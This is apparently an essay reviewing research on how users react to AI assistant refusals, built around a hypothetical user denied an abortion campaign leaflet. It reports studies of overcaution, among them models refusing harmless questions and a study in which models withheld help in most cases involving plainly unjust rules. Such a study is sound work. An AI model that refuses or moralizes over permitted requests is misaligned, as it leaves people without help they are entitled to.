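People who believe in fair procedure can object that the Swedish experiments concern the wrong kind of decision. A ban on religious symbols is a policy that applies to everyone in a municipality, while the rejection of a building permit concerns one applicant, who expects the official to look at the details and be polite. Esaiasson and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and warn against applying findings about one kind of decision to the other. They leave open whether procedure matters less for policies, as the social psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind suggested.

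The refusal Joel received is more like the building permit. He explained what he wanted in his own words, and the assistant answered him individually and could have considered his circumstances. But the refusal may also result from a general rule, such as a rule against campaign material about abortion. Joel may have no complaint about how the assistant handled his request and still object to the rule, in which case he is reacting to a policy.

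In *Will citizens take no for an answer?*, Esaiasson (2010) ran two scenario experiments in which an official always turned people down and only the official's conduct varied. Better conduct made people more willing to accept the decision, but it mattered much less than whether they felt fairly treated, so link A is again a weak point. People who believed they had a moral right to a favorable decision were less willing to accept a refusal, however the official treated them. Since everyone was refused, we cannot tell from these experiments whether a favorable decision would have mattered more.

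Listening may make a decision easier to accept only if people believe they were heard. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* combines a survey experiment with a study of a real case. It reports that politicians could make unwelcome policies easier to accept by being responsive, provided that citizens were convinced the politicians had paid attention to their views. Joel may doubt that his reasons influenced the assistant's answer.

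In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril found that procedure mattered more than the outcome in a Portuguese experiment whose design was largely based on the Swedish one. Before the 2017 local elections, 939 people imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring old buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. In the fair versions, the mayor let citizens speak at a meeting, consulted independent experts, or published the arguments in advance. In the unfair versions, the mayor decided behind closed doors, consulted only local leaders from the same party, or released the documents afterwards and only on request.

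The mayor always chose accessibility. Participants then said how satisfied they were with the city council and whether they were more willing to vote for the mayor. Fair procedure raised satisfaction about twice as much as getting the preferred project did (0.37 to 0.48 against about 0.20, in standardized units).

One reason for the difference may be that Magalhães and Abril asked about support for the authority, while Esaiasson and colleagues asked about acceptance of the decision. A person can dislike a decision and still think well of whoever made it. Perceived legitimacy concerns both, so fair procedure might still help AI companies build it. But Pan and colleagues also asked about the decision maker, and found that the outcome mattered more.

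The stakes are a more likely explanation. Both of the mayor's projects were worthwhile, and few people would feel defeated if their town built a ramp instead of restoring a facade. Joel, by contrast, thinks the other side is wrong about abortion, and he didn't get the leaflet he asked for. The unfair versions were also blatant, so some of the effect probably came from people punishing a bad mayor. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers contacted mainly through social networks and email.

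### Whether fairness helps losers most

An average over winners and losers could hide how fair procedure affects people who get a refusal. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's framework implies that procedure matters more when the outcome is bad. Someone who gets his leaflet has little reason to care how the assistant decided, while someone who is refused may look closely at how it treated him. If so, the Swedish averages would underestimate the value of fair procedure for refusals.

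The evidence is mixed on whether fair procedure matters more to people who get a bad outcome. Magalhães and Abril found this pattern for voice, neutrality and transparency, but it was statistically significant only in the transparency experiment, where the outcome mattered less to people who thought the decision was fair. Martin and Waldman found that an appeal raised ratings of bad outcomes and made no real difference to ratings of good ones, which also fits. But Esaiasson and colleagues found no such interaction, and Pan and colleagues found no sizeable one. In the TikTok experiment, users who disagreed with an algorithm's decision thought less of the decision when they could contest it, which is nearly the reverse. So an AI company can't assume that people it has refused will be especially grateful for fair treatment.

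### A small effect or none

The Swedish experiments support the claim that procedure has a small effect on whether people accept a decision, rather than none. In most of them the effect was not statistically significant, but more than half had fewer than 200 participants, which is too few to tell a small effect from none. The 28th experiment was much larger and still found almost no effect, so for public policies the effect is probably very small.

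The second claim is hard to defend for decisions about one person. People were more accepting of a refusal when the official behaved well, and an appeal made bad results from a computer program seem considerably more legitimate. The claim also depends on what counts as procedure. Impact assessments and technical diagrams had no effect, while a biased experimenter and the use of race had a substantial negative effect.

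Even a small effect from fair procedure is worth having when a company is sure it should refuse. If someone asks for help with a weapon, the company cannot improve the outcome, only the way the assistant declines. Joel's leaflet is different because the company could allow it. Offering to summarize the abortion debate also improves the outcome a little, since it gives Joel something he can use, so if people respond well to such offers, that is not necessarily evidence for fair procedure.

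None of these experiments followed people for long. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures might build trust in an authority over the years even if they don't win acceptance for a single decision, and the Swedish railway study found a modest effect of this kind after two years. But Esch and colleagues warn that groups who keep getting bad results from AI systems may come to trust them less and stop using them. The same could happen to religious conservatives if an assistant declined their requests more often than other people's, even if it did so politely.

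## The case that distrust and moral conviction block the effect

Few of the people in these experiments had a reason to distrust the authority before it made a decision. Joel may have one, because he may believe that AI companies look down on churches like his. He may also think abortion is so plainly wrong that no procedure could justify turning his leaflet down. On the third view, fair procedure can win acceptance only from someone who holds neither belief.

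The two beliefs would interfere with different links in the model that Esaiasson and colleagues tested. If Joel expects bias, he may not see a fair hearing as fair, so the actual procedure would no longer affect perceived fairness (link A). If he holds a moral conviction, he may agree that the hearing was fair but still reject the refusal, so perceived fairness would no longer affect acceptance (link B).

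### A manager from the other department

People generally expect members of other groups to favor their own side. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue that this helps explain why fair procedure often has little effect when the authority is an outsider. Lind and Tyler had already explained this by proposing that people care less about their standing in a group that isn't theirs. If Ståhl and colleagues are right, people would respond to fair treatment from an outsider as long as they thought it sincere, and a company can do more about whether it seems sincere than about whether users identify with it.

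In their first experiment, 128 students at a Swedish university each imagined working in the Blue department of a company. A senior manager of the Red department had to choose either the student or a Red employee to lead an important project. The researchers made eight versions of the story by independently varying three things: whether Blue colleagues said that the manager often or never favored his own department, whether both candidates or neither could argue their case, and whether the manager chose the student.

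The second experiment was less hypothetical. Another 128 students took a bogus test and were told they had a "holistic" style of thinking. Each student then spent ten minutes counting patterned squares on a computer, supposedly alongside a supervisor and another worker who both had a "detail-focused" style. The supervisor would give a bonus prize to either the student or the other worker. Some students read that earlier participants of both styles had found this supervisor unbiased, and others read that holistic participants had found the supervisor biased. The supervisor then either asked for the student's opinion about the prize or sent a message showing no interest in it. After learning who had won, the students said how strongly they would criticize the supervisor or protest if they could.

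All the averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| | With voice | Without voice |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept the decision, unbiased manager | 6.61 | 5.94 |
| Willingness to accept the decision, biased manager | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Intention to protest, unbiased supervisor | 2.95 | 4.36 |
| Intention to protest, biased supervisor | 3.63 | 3.83 |

A chance to voice their views made people more accepting and less inclined to protest when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. When the authority had a reputation for bias, that chance made no statistically significant difference in either experiment.

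The students most inclined to protest were those ignored by a supposedly unbiased supervisor. Ståhl and colleagues don't report testing whether these students differed from those ignored by a biased supervisor, but people who expect little have less reason to be disappointed. A company known for neutrality may have more to gain from considerate refusals and more to lose from curt ones.

### Fair steps as strategy

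Ståhl and colleagues think that people who expect bias treat a fair step as a tactic. A biased company could easily have its assistant ask Joel what the leaflet is for, which would make the refusal look better considered than it was. Ståhl and colleagues cite two earlier findings consistent with this. In 1985 Tyler and two colleagues reported that letting people give their views did not help when they doubted that the authority would consider them. In an experiment that David De Cremer published in 2004, an authority evaluated people's performance on tests. Accurate methods made the procedure seem fairer and made people feel better about it, but only if they expected the authority to be unbiased. If they expected bias, they were equally negative whether or not the methods were accurate.

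The students' satisfaction with their treatment supports part of this explanation. Voice raised their satisfaction from 4.44 to 5.59 when the supervisor was unbiased, but only from 4.75 to 4.91 when the supervisor was biased. This difference in satisfaction statistically accounted for the difference in their intentions to protest. But the researchers didn't ask whether the students thought the supervisor was insincere in asking for their opinion. The students may instead have assumed that their opinion would change nothing, as Thibaut and Walker's theory implies, or not have seen being asked as a sign of respect, as Lind and Tyler's implies. Ståhl and colleagues suspect both played a part.

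But in their first experiment, students who could argue their case gave the manager ratings for respect and trust that were about one point higher, even when he had a reputation for bias. Those ratings are closer to perceived legitimacy than willingness to go along with one decision is. That willingness was high in every version of the story, probably because employees usually do what managers decide. The result suggests that expected bias does not block the effect of a hearing altogether. It seems to have stopped the hearing from making the decision more acceptable, but the manager still gained some respect.

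Expected bias also seemed to make the outcome matter more. Getting the job raised ratings of the biased manager by 1.9 points and ratings of the unbiased one by 0.7. In the second experiment, students who lost the prize were more inclined to protest than students who won it, but only under the biased supervisor. Both patterns fell just short of statistical significance. If they are real, people in the experiments where the outcome outweighed the procedure may not just have been bad losers. Students who expected bias also thought a loss was less fair, which partly explained their wish to protest, and they may have seen the loss as discrimination. Joel would take a refusal as confirmation of what he already believed about the company.

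People who are suspicious of an authority still seem to mind being treated badly. *How do people react to negative procedures* (van Prooijen, van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which some participants were denied a chance to give their opinion while another participant was given one. They reacted worst when they had reason to suspect that the experimenter favored the other person's group. If an assistant asks Dana about her leaflet and turns Joel down at once, he should mind this most if he already distrusts the company. A company that has lost a group's trust may therefore gain little by treating its members well but still lose a good deal by treating them badly.

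Ståhl and colleagues used groups based on styles of thinking, such as being detail-focused, and people have no long-standing grievances against such groups. They also told each student explicitly about the authority's reputation. A user who thinks AI assistants lean to the left, or who has heard a politician accuse the company of bias, has a similar impression of the authority's reputation and has probably held it for longer than the students had.

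Dana might also expect bias, but in her favor. Ståhl and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people would still welcome a hearing from an authority in their own group that was known to favor the group, and would not blame a bad outcome on discrimination. If Dana thinks the company shares her politics, she may see a refusal as the result of an overcautious rule, while Joel takes the same words as an insult.

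### Telling people that an AI is unbiased

Ståhl and colleagues advise authorities to tell people explicitly and truthfully that they are not biased. This could be bad advice for an AI company. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (University of Kansas, 2025) describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler in which nearly 250 people applied online for a role they wanted. They learned whether they had got it and whether a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Knowing who or what had decided made little difference on its own to how fair they thought the decision was.

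Some applicants also read that the decision maker had already made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This assurance made the decision seem fairer when a manager made it, with or without an algorithm. When an algorithm decided alone, the assurance made the decision seem less fair than saying nothing about bias. Piercy summarizes the applicants' attitude as "I'd rather you tell me nothing than tell me AI is not biased."

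Piercy suspects that people think machines can't understand human beings, and many of the Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' study faulted the algorithm for the same reason. If Piercy is right, the applicants may have doubted the algorithm's competence more than its neutrality. They had no political quarrel with it, so the experiment can't show how conservatives or liberals would react to the same assurance. But it gives a company little reason to expect that telling Joel the assistant treats all sides equally will reassure him.

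Applicants did respond well to a justification, for example that they lacked a qualification others had. Such a justification concerned the applicant's own case, unlike the general explanations in the German experiment by Esch and colleagues, and it did not require the applicant to trust the algorithm's character.

Who vouches for the decision maker probably matters too. The Swedish students heard about the manager from colleagues in their own department, and about the supervisor from earlier participants, some of whom shared their thinking style. The job applicants had only a bare statement. Joel might well dismiss a company's own matched-pair tests but believe a friend from church who had asked the assistant for both leaflets.

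### Attitudes that feel like facts

Better evidence of neutrality might persuade someone who expects bias, but it would do much less to persuade someone who thinks the refusal itself is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied people with this kind of moral objection for more than two decades.

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral convictions. Preferences are matters of taste, and people don't mind if others have different ones. Conventions depend on a group and its authorities. Americans, for example, think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but not in Britain. People experience a moral conviction as a truth that holds everywhere, whatever the authorities think. In a combined analysis of 21 political issues, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see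 their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for everyone (0.44).

Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. On this approach, no issue is moral in itself, not even abortion. Dana may want abortion to stay legal mainly because she would like the option for herself, which is a preference, or she may think it deeply wrong for a state to force a woman to give birth, which is a moral conviction. Her vote and her leaflet could be the same in both cases, but she would probably react very differently to a refusal.

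People who feel sure of the right answer can judge an authority, such as a court, by whether it reaches that answer, and take a decision they think is wrong as a sign that the institution is broken. They are not suspicious of institutions in general. Skitka (2002) found that having a moral stake in abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions did not visibly threaten their position.

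Bauman and Skitka's 2009 experiment comes closest to the leaflet. According to the 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues, participants took part in a group decision about a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or contradicted their own position on abortion. Only some had a say in how to divide the money. They thought this was fairer than having no say, but it did not make the choice of charity seem any fairer to them. Among people with a strong moral conviction about abortion, only the charity's position affected how fair they thought the decision was. This is what we would expect if link B were broken, though the result concerns the fairness of the decision and not people's willingness to accept it.

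In another experiment, by Skitka and Houston, people read about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before it. Those who believed he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those who believed he was innocent thought it equally unfair. The trial mattered only to people who did not know whether he was guilty. The researchers treated certainty about guilt as a source of moral conviction, which differs from a long-held view on abortion. Still, users who are unsure what an assistant should do would probably pay more attention to how it reached its decision.

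Letting the public write a company's rules, as Abiri would like, would not get around the problem when people object to a rule on moral grounds. According to the same review, people with strong moral convictions keep their position when they learn that most others disagree, even if they have to state it in public. Public authorship could answer Joel's complaint that nobody elected the company, but if he thinks the rule is immoral, a majority vote for it will not change his mind.

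### The Supreme Court and assisted suicide

In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of Oregon's law allowing physician-assisted suicide. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle surveyed the same Americans about the Court before and after the ruling. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide best predicted how fair they thought the ruling was and whether they accepted it. People who opposed assisted suicide on moral grounds thought the ruling unfair and not binding, however legitimate they had considered the Court before. Tyler's theory implies, by contrast, that people who had considered the Court fair and legitimate should have been readier to accept a ruling they disliked.

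*Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) reports that after the ruling, moral supporters of assisted suicide considered the Court more legitimate and moral opponents considered it less legitimate. Researchers later repeated the study with the Court's decision in favor of same-sex marriage.

This is stronger evidence than the scenario experiments in one respect, because people were reacting to a real decision by a powerful institution. But the researchers could not randomly assign moral convictions, so people who hold them may differ from others in other ways. Skitka's group usually controls for how extreme, important or certain an attitude is, and still finds effects of moral conviction.

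Such reactions may affect behavior. Mullen and Nadler (2008) gave people an account of a trial whose outcome supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. They also gave them a questionnaire and a pen to return. People were more likely to steal the pen if the outcome had opposed their convictions than if it had supported them. By analogy, a user who finds a refusal immoral might feel less bound by the company's other rules and more entitled to trick the assistant into writing the leaflet.

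### Religious and morally convinced users

In *Gut Reactions*, Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 727 Americans about whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision on assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less, but more religious people trusted it more. This suggests that Joel is not necessarily someone whom no procedure can satisfy just because his church is going to print his leaflet.

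Moral conviction and religiosity had small effects of almost equal size on trust in the Court, with standardized coefficients of -0.10 and 0.11. People with stronger moral convictions also answered faster, which Wisneski and colleagues take as a sign that their distrust was a gut reaction. Among people with strong moral convictions, supporters and opponents of assisted suicide were equally wary of the Court, even before it had done anything they could object to.

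The same contrast appeared after the ruling. People whose views on assisted suicide were rooted in religion disliked the decision and thought it unfair, but their opinion of the Court's legitimacy did not change. Only moral conviction was associated with a change in that opinion. Skitka and colleagues argue that this is because religious beliefs rest partly on authority, such as scripture or church teaching. If a church dropped its rule against eating pork, most members would probably start eating it, but someone who thinks eating meat is morally wrong would not change their mind just because an authority did.

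Distinguishing moral from religious conviction would be of little practical use if nearly all religious people also held moral convictions. Skitka and colleagues checked how closely the two are related in 19 studies with 12,284 participants and 30 issues. The correlation between the moral and religious basis of an attitude averaged 0.38, which means that the two share about 14% of their variation. It ranged from 0.14 for laws against discrimination toward gay and transgender people to 0.61 for building nuclear power plants, and was only very slightly higher among religious people. Most participants were Americans recruited online, and the result might be different in a country where nearly everyone thinks morality requires God.

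A survey that compared religious with secular users could therefore miss those with strong moral convictions, who matter most here. A religious user may oppose abortion mainly because his church does and readily accept a polite refusal, while a secular user with a fierce conviction about women's rights may never forgive one. Religious people also may not trust an AI company, which holds no public office, as they trusted the Supreme Court.

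### Napier and Tyler's objection

In 2008 Napier and Tyler questioned whether moral convictions override procedural fairness. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that they do. When people have a strong moral conviction about an outcome, Skitka and Mullen argued, their acceptance of the decision and their sense of its fairness depend mainly on whether they think it is morally correct. How fair they thought the procedure was before the decision has little or no effect. The two sides also disagreed about how to analyze the data, and Skitka and Mullen defended their method.

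In their reply, they concede that people's opinion of a procedure before the outcome sometimes predicts their opinion of it afterwards, even when they have a moral stake in the result. So a person with strong moral convictions can still believe a procedure was fair while rejecting its outcome. An AI company might settle for that, because a user who thinks a refusal was wrong but honest is less likely to tell friends that the assistant is rigged.

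The timing of the fairness ratings also matters. The outcome cannot influence ratings collected before the decision, but those ratings miss anything that comes with the decision, such as the reason for it or the tone. When an assistant declines a request at once, nearly all of the procedure the user sees is in the refusal. A company can therefore learn more from the Supreme Court studies about the value of a reputation for fairness than about the value of a well-explained refusal. The donation experiment is harder to discount, because the researchers controlled who had a say.

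The Supreme Court's ruling on abortion settled a question that people felt strongly about, while an assistant that declines to write a leaflet on the subject leaves the law unchanged. Joel can still write the leaflet himself by the evening. Moral conviction may have less effect when so little depends on the decision, although the donation in the experiment did not settle anything about abortion either.

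### What to expect from Dana and Joel

If the third view is right, the same considerate refusal should have different results depending on what the user believes beforehand. For Joel, the possibilities look like this:

| What Joel believes beforehand | Likely effect of a hearing and a reason |
|---|---|
| He expects fair treatment and has no moral conviction about abortion | He thinks the procedure fair and accepts the refusal more readily |
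| He expects bias and has no moral conviction | He suspects a show and is no more willing to accept the refusal |
| He expects fair treatment and has a moral conviction | He agrees that the assistant heard him out, and still thinks the refusal wrong |
| He expects bias and has a moral conviction | He sees the refusal as both wrong and rigged |

None of these researchers measured expected bias and moral conviction in the same people, so the last row is a guess. The two may often go together, since people with moral convictions distrusted the Supreme Court before it ruled.

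A rule against leaflets for either side would also affect these users differently. It should help with someone who expects bias, if he believes the assistant turns Dana away too. Someone with a moral conviction may find this even-handedness offensive because it treats what he considers a truth and a grave error as equally respectable. According to Skitka and colleagues' review, people who see an issue in moral terms also think worse of compromises on it and of politicians willing to negotiate. Such a person might see an offer to summarize both sides of the debate as another compromise.

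People who ask for campaign leaflets are unlikely to be typical users. The same review cites an analysis of 39,085 responses on 40 issues, in which people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote and to campaign. This was equally true on the left and the right. So when an assistant declines to write a leaflet about abortion, a fair procedure is less likely to win over the person asking than the average voter.

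## How wording and reasons change reactions to an AI refusal

A company has little control over what Joel believes about it before he asks for his leaflet, but it decides how its assistant refuses him. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested how people react to differently worded refusals, though few of the requests they used were political. Most of the researchers also asked how much people liked a refusal, and a person can dislike a refusal he thinks was right.

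*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that compared four styles of denial, both on requests beyond a chatbot's technical abilities and on requests that a policy ruled out. People found a brief denial without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked a style that diverted the conversation.

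### Five responses to a harmless question

Zheng and colleagues took three of their five responses from Wester and colleagues. In the Zheng study, 480 participants in the United States each put two questions to each of four chatbots. The questions looked harmless, but participants were given a purpose to imagine for each one. For example, they might ask for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to offend particular groups. For half of the participants, the chatbots refused questions with harmful purposes and answered those with harmless ones. For the other half, they did the reverse.

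Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7 right after reading it, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
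| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

People liked full compliance best. A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Redirection did no better than an explanation, although people had liked the diverting style in the earlier study.

Adding an explanation to a direct refusal recovered less than a quarter of the lost satisfaction, but almost two-fifths of the loss in appropriateness and more than half of the loss in transparency. Someone who believes fair procedure matters would predict roughly this pattern. Joel still doesn't get his leaflet, so he stays dissatisfied, but he may think better of how the assistant behaved if it gives him a reason.

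However, the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in the appropriateness ratings, while the participant's purpose explained almost none. Even participants told to imagine a harmful purpose thought it appropriate for the chatbot to help them, which casts doubt on the ratings. They may have let the outcome influence their judgment, as Esaiasson and colleagues found with perceived fairness. Or they may not have taken the imagined purpose seriously, which Zheng and colleagues could not check.

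The questions probably made every refusal look worse, because few people would expect a chatbot to refuse them. Participants asked how vaccines work, what a balanced diet does for you and how to light a fire without matches. The question closest to politics was about the effects of inflation, and its harmful purpose was to write a misleading speech for a political group. A refusal to write about abortion would surprise people less, but it would give them more reason to wonder which political side the company favors.

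### When refusals become frequent

Someone who writes a lot of campaign material may get several refusals in an afternoon. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons still help when refusals are repeated. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI's responses. Some responses were correct, others were deliberately false, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group.

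Some participants read only that the AI was unable to answer. Others also read a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5.

| Satisfaction with refusals | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 answers were refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 answers were refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 |

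The reason clearly improved reactions when refusals were rare, but when there were four, the improvement was not statistically significant. Even in the best case, people were far from satisfied. They preferred a false answer to any refusal, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

Participants also gave the AI an overall rating, which combined 13 items such as how trustworthy, competent and likable it was. Neither how often the AI refused nor whether it gave reasons changed this rating, except that people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated an AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than one that sometimes did. A company that explains its assistant's refusals may therefore make them less annoying without improving the assistant's reputation.

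It is doubtful how far this applies to Joel, because the refusals in the experiment expressed a lack of knowledge. Nahar and colleagues left out political and religious questions, and no participant learned that a company had decided what they could have. An AI that repeatedly lacks information looks incompetent, and repeating the explanation does not help. Four refusals under a rule against campaign leaflets could look consistent to Joel, or like a deliberate effort against his cause. The effect of repeated refusals might then depend on what he already thinks of the company.

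Repetition may also have weakened the explanations. Participants with four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a reason that fits every question starts to seem empty. If this is why the benefit faded, an assistant could avoid the problem by writing a new explanation each time. In an exploratory result, people who had read reasons were also less negative about AI refusals in general after the session, however many they had received. This suggests that the reasons helped somewhat even when refusals were frequent.

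It is safest for a company not to rely on explanations to make up for refusing too often. By the tenth refusal, Joel will probably be about as tired of them whether the wording is considerate or curt.

### Votes for the other chatbot

In the experiments so far, researchers supplied the requests, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, write their own. They see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a language model he had trained to recognize refusals.

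Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as a lack of current data, won 16%, and refusals for ethical reasons won 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

Pasch counted refusals on grounds of safety, law or propriety as ethical, but his own example, a short apology to someone who asked how to hack a computer, gives no reason. His results therefore don't establish that people resent ethical reasons more than technical ones. Visitors may have resented being denied something the model could obviously have done, particularly when a rival answer next to the refusal showed it was possible. A user with only one assistant has no such comparison, so he would probably react less badly than the votes suggest.

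People were somewhat more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was plainly objectionable. These refusals won 11% of the time if an automated moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% if it hadn't. About 70% of ethical refusals were to requests the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Win rates also varied with wording. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate nine percentage points higher, a large difference given an average of 8%. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request also did slightly better. Longer refusals are more likely to include a reason or an alternative, but Pasch measured only their length. Voters on such sites also tend to favor long answers anyway, and the wording was not randomly assigned.

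### Reasons about the person's own case

The best evidence on what a reason should contain concerns government offices. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 Germans to judge three official decisions: one on an asylum seeker's request to move to a center near his sister, one on a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her child, and one on a graduate's application to a master's program. Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read that the decision was fully automated.

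Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter, one of which gave no reason. For each of the other four, the table describes the daycare version and shows how much fairer people rated the decision than when the letter gave no reason, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
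| Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centers | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The mother could have had an offer if she had considered centers farther away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The chosen centers have no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

An empty reference to regulations helped a little. Reasons about the person's own case helped two to four times as much, and they helped more when the decision was automated than when a human made it. Without a reason, people rated the automated decision about 0.58 points less fair than the human one. When the letter stated the specific cause, the gap was about 0.17 points.

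This fits the earlier finding that job applicants responded well to a reason specific to their own application. It is also one of the few findings in which a fair procedural step improves reactions more when a machine takes it than when a person does.

"My guidelines don't allow this" resembles the reference to regulations. "I don't write campaign material about abortion for either side" states a general rule. To give Joel an individual reason, the assistant would have to address his own request, for example by saying that it can describe what the ban would do but won't add the appeal to vote for it.

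A company that wants to be neutral may find it difficult to give specific reasons for refusals. A flat rule against campaign leaflets is easy to apply equally to Dana and Joel, but it leaves the assistant little to say about either request in particular. A rule that depends on the details of each leaflet allows better reasons, but also gives the assistant more chances to treat the two sides differently.

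In the daycare letters, stating the specific cause worked significantly better than telling the mother what would have changed the answer, perhaps because the second version implied that she should have been less choosy. Joel might react the same way if the assistant told him it would have helped with a more moderate leaflet.

Individual reasons also helped least in the asylum case, which was the most politically charged. Across human and automated decisions, stating the specific cause raised fairness ratings by 0.63 points in that case and by 1.46 in the daycare case. The cases differed in other ways, so politics may not explain the gap. Participants were also judging what happened to somebody else, while Joel would be judging a refusal he received himself.

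### Five kinds of reason

Henning and Langenbach varied how specific a reason was. What the reason appeals to probably matters too. Li and colleagues grouped appeals to harm, law and morality into a single "ethics-based" category, but a user who disagrees with a refusal could respond to each differently.

| Kind of reason | How it might sound in Joel's case | What he could dispute |
|---|---|---|
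| Lack of knowledge | "I don't know enough about this ballot measure." | Whether this is true |
| Company policy | "My guidelines don't allow campaign material." | The company's right to make the rule |
| Law | "An unsigned leaflet would break your state's election law." | What the law requires, or whether it is just |
| Harm | "The medical claim you want included could mislead patients." | The evidence |
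| Moral judgment | "It would be wrong to campaign for this." | The assistant's morals |

When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's policy, and 1% cited a lack of ability. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals and the older GPT-4o giving no reason in 92%. The requests covered topics such as violent crime, where it is natural to cite harm, so the proportions could be quite different for requests for political leaflets.

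Lack of knowledge is probably the least insulting reason for a refusal, since it implies nothing about the user. But in Joel's case it would usually be false. An assistant that has just written him a leaflet about a school tax can write leaflets, and he will not believe that it is unable to write one about abortion.

Citing company policy is more honest. It also does not judge Joel, which may be why it appeals to cautious companies. But for someone who expects bias, it attributes the refusal to the company he suspects.

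Legal and factual reasons give a user something to check or correct. If the problem is a missing sponsor's name, Joel can add it. If the problem is a disputed medical claim, he can remove it or provide a source, and the assistant can then write the leaflet. Harm is less useful as a reason when the two sides disagree about what counts as harm. Joel thinks abortion harms a child and Dana thinks a ban harms women, so an assistant that calls either leaflet harmful comes close to making a moral judgment.

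Chatbots seem to make such judgments often. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots refusing unsafe requests tended to apologize first and then use moral language, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. No model in their main analysis softened a refusal by expressing doubt.

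Neither Zappavigna nor Li and colleagues tested how users react to this language. Research on moral conviction suggests that Joel would react badly to it if he holds a moral conviction about abortion, so OpenAI's old rule against preaching was probably sensible.

### When the reason is a rule

A refusal that cites a law or policy raises the question of whether the rule deserves to be followed. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied how AI models handle that question, using an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most involved a rule that was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or should have allowed an exception. In one, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censors. An automated check kept only cases in which a politically moderate observer would see at once that the rule did not deserve compliance.

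The models withheld practical help in 75.4% of these cases, including those where they responded sympathetically and suggested legal channels but didn't help with the request itself. They still declined about 60% of the time when the request required no dangerous knowledge. They did distinguish between rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4% of requests to evade reasonable ones.

The models often considered whether a rule was just, although the title suggests they never did. In 57.5% of cases with a bad rule, the response discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, and most refusals included such a discussion. The true share is probably lower, because an AI model classified the responses and tended to find more of this reasoning than human reviewers did. Still, the models commonly engaged with the user's objection to the rule and refused anyway.

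Joel may also be objecting to a rule, in his case the company's own. An assistant that discusses his objection gives him a kind of voice, which may help a little even when the refusal stands. But if the assistant grants that he has a point and then declines as if he didn't, he may conclude that the discussion was for show. Pattison and colleagues did not test users, and they deliberately left out contested cases. Moderate observers would disagree about whether a ban on abortion leaflets is a bad rule, so it is a contested case.

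### Liking a refusal and accepting it

None of these researchers measured perceived legitimacy. They asked about satisfaction, frustration, helpfulness, appropriateness, transparency or fairness, or counted votes. None asked whether the assistant or its maker was entitled to refuse, the kind of question Pan and colleagues asked about the people and programs that remove posts from Facebook.

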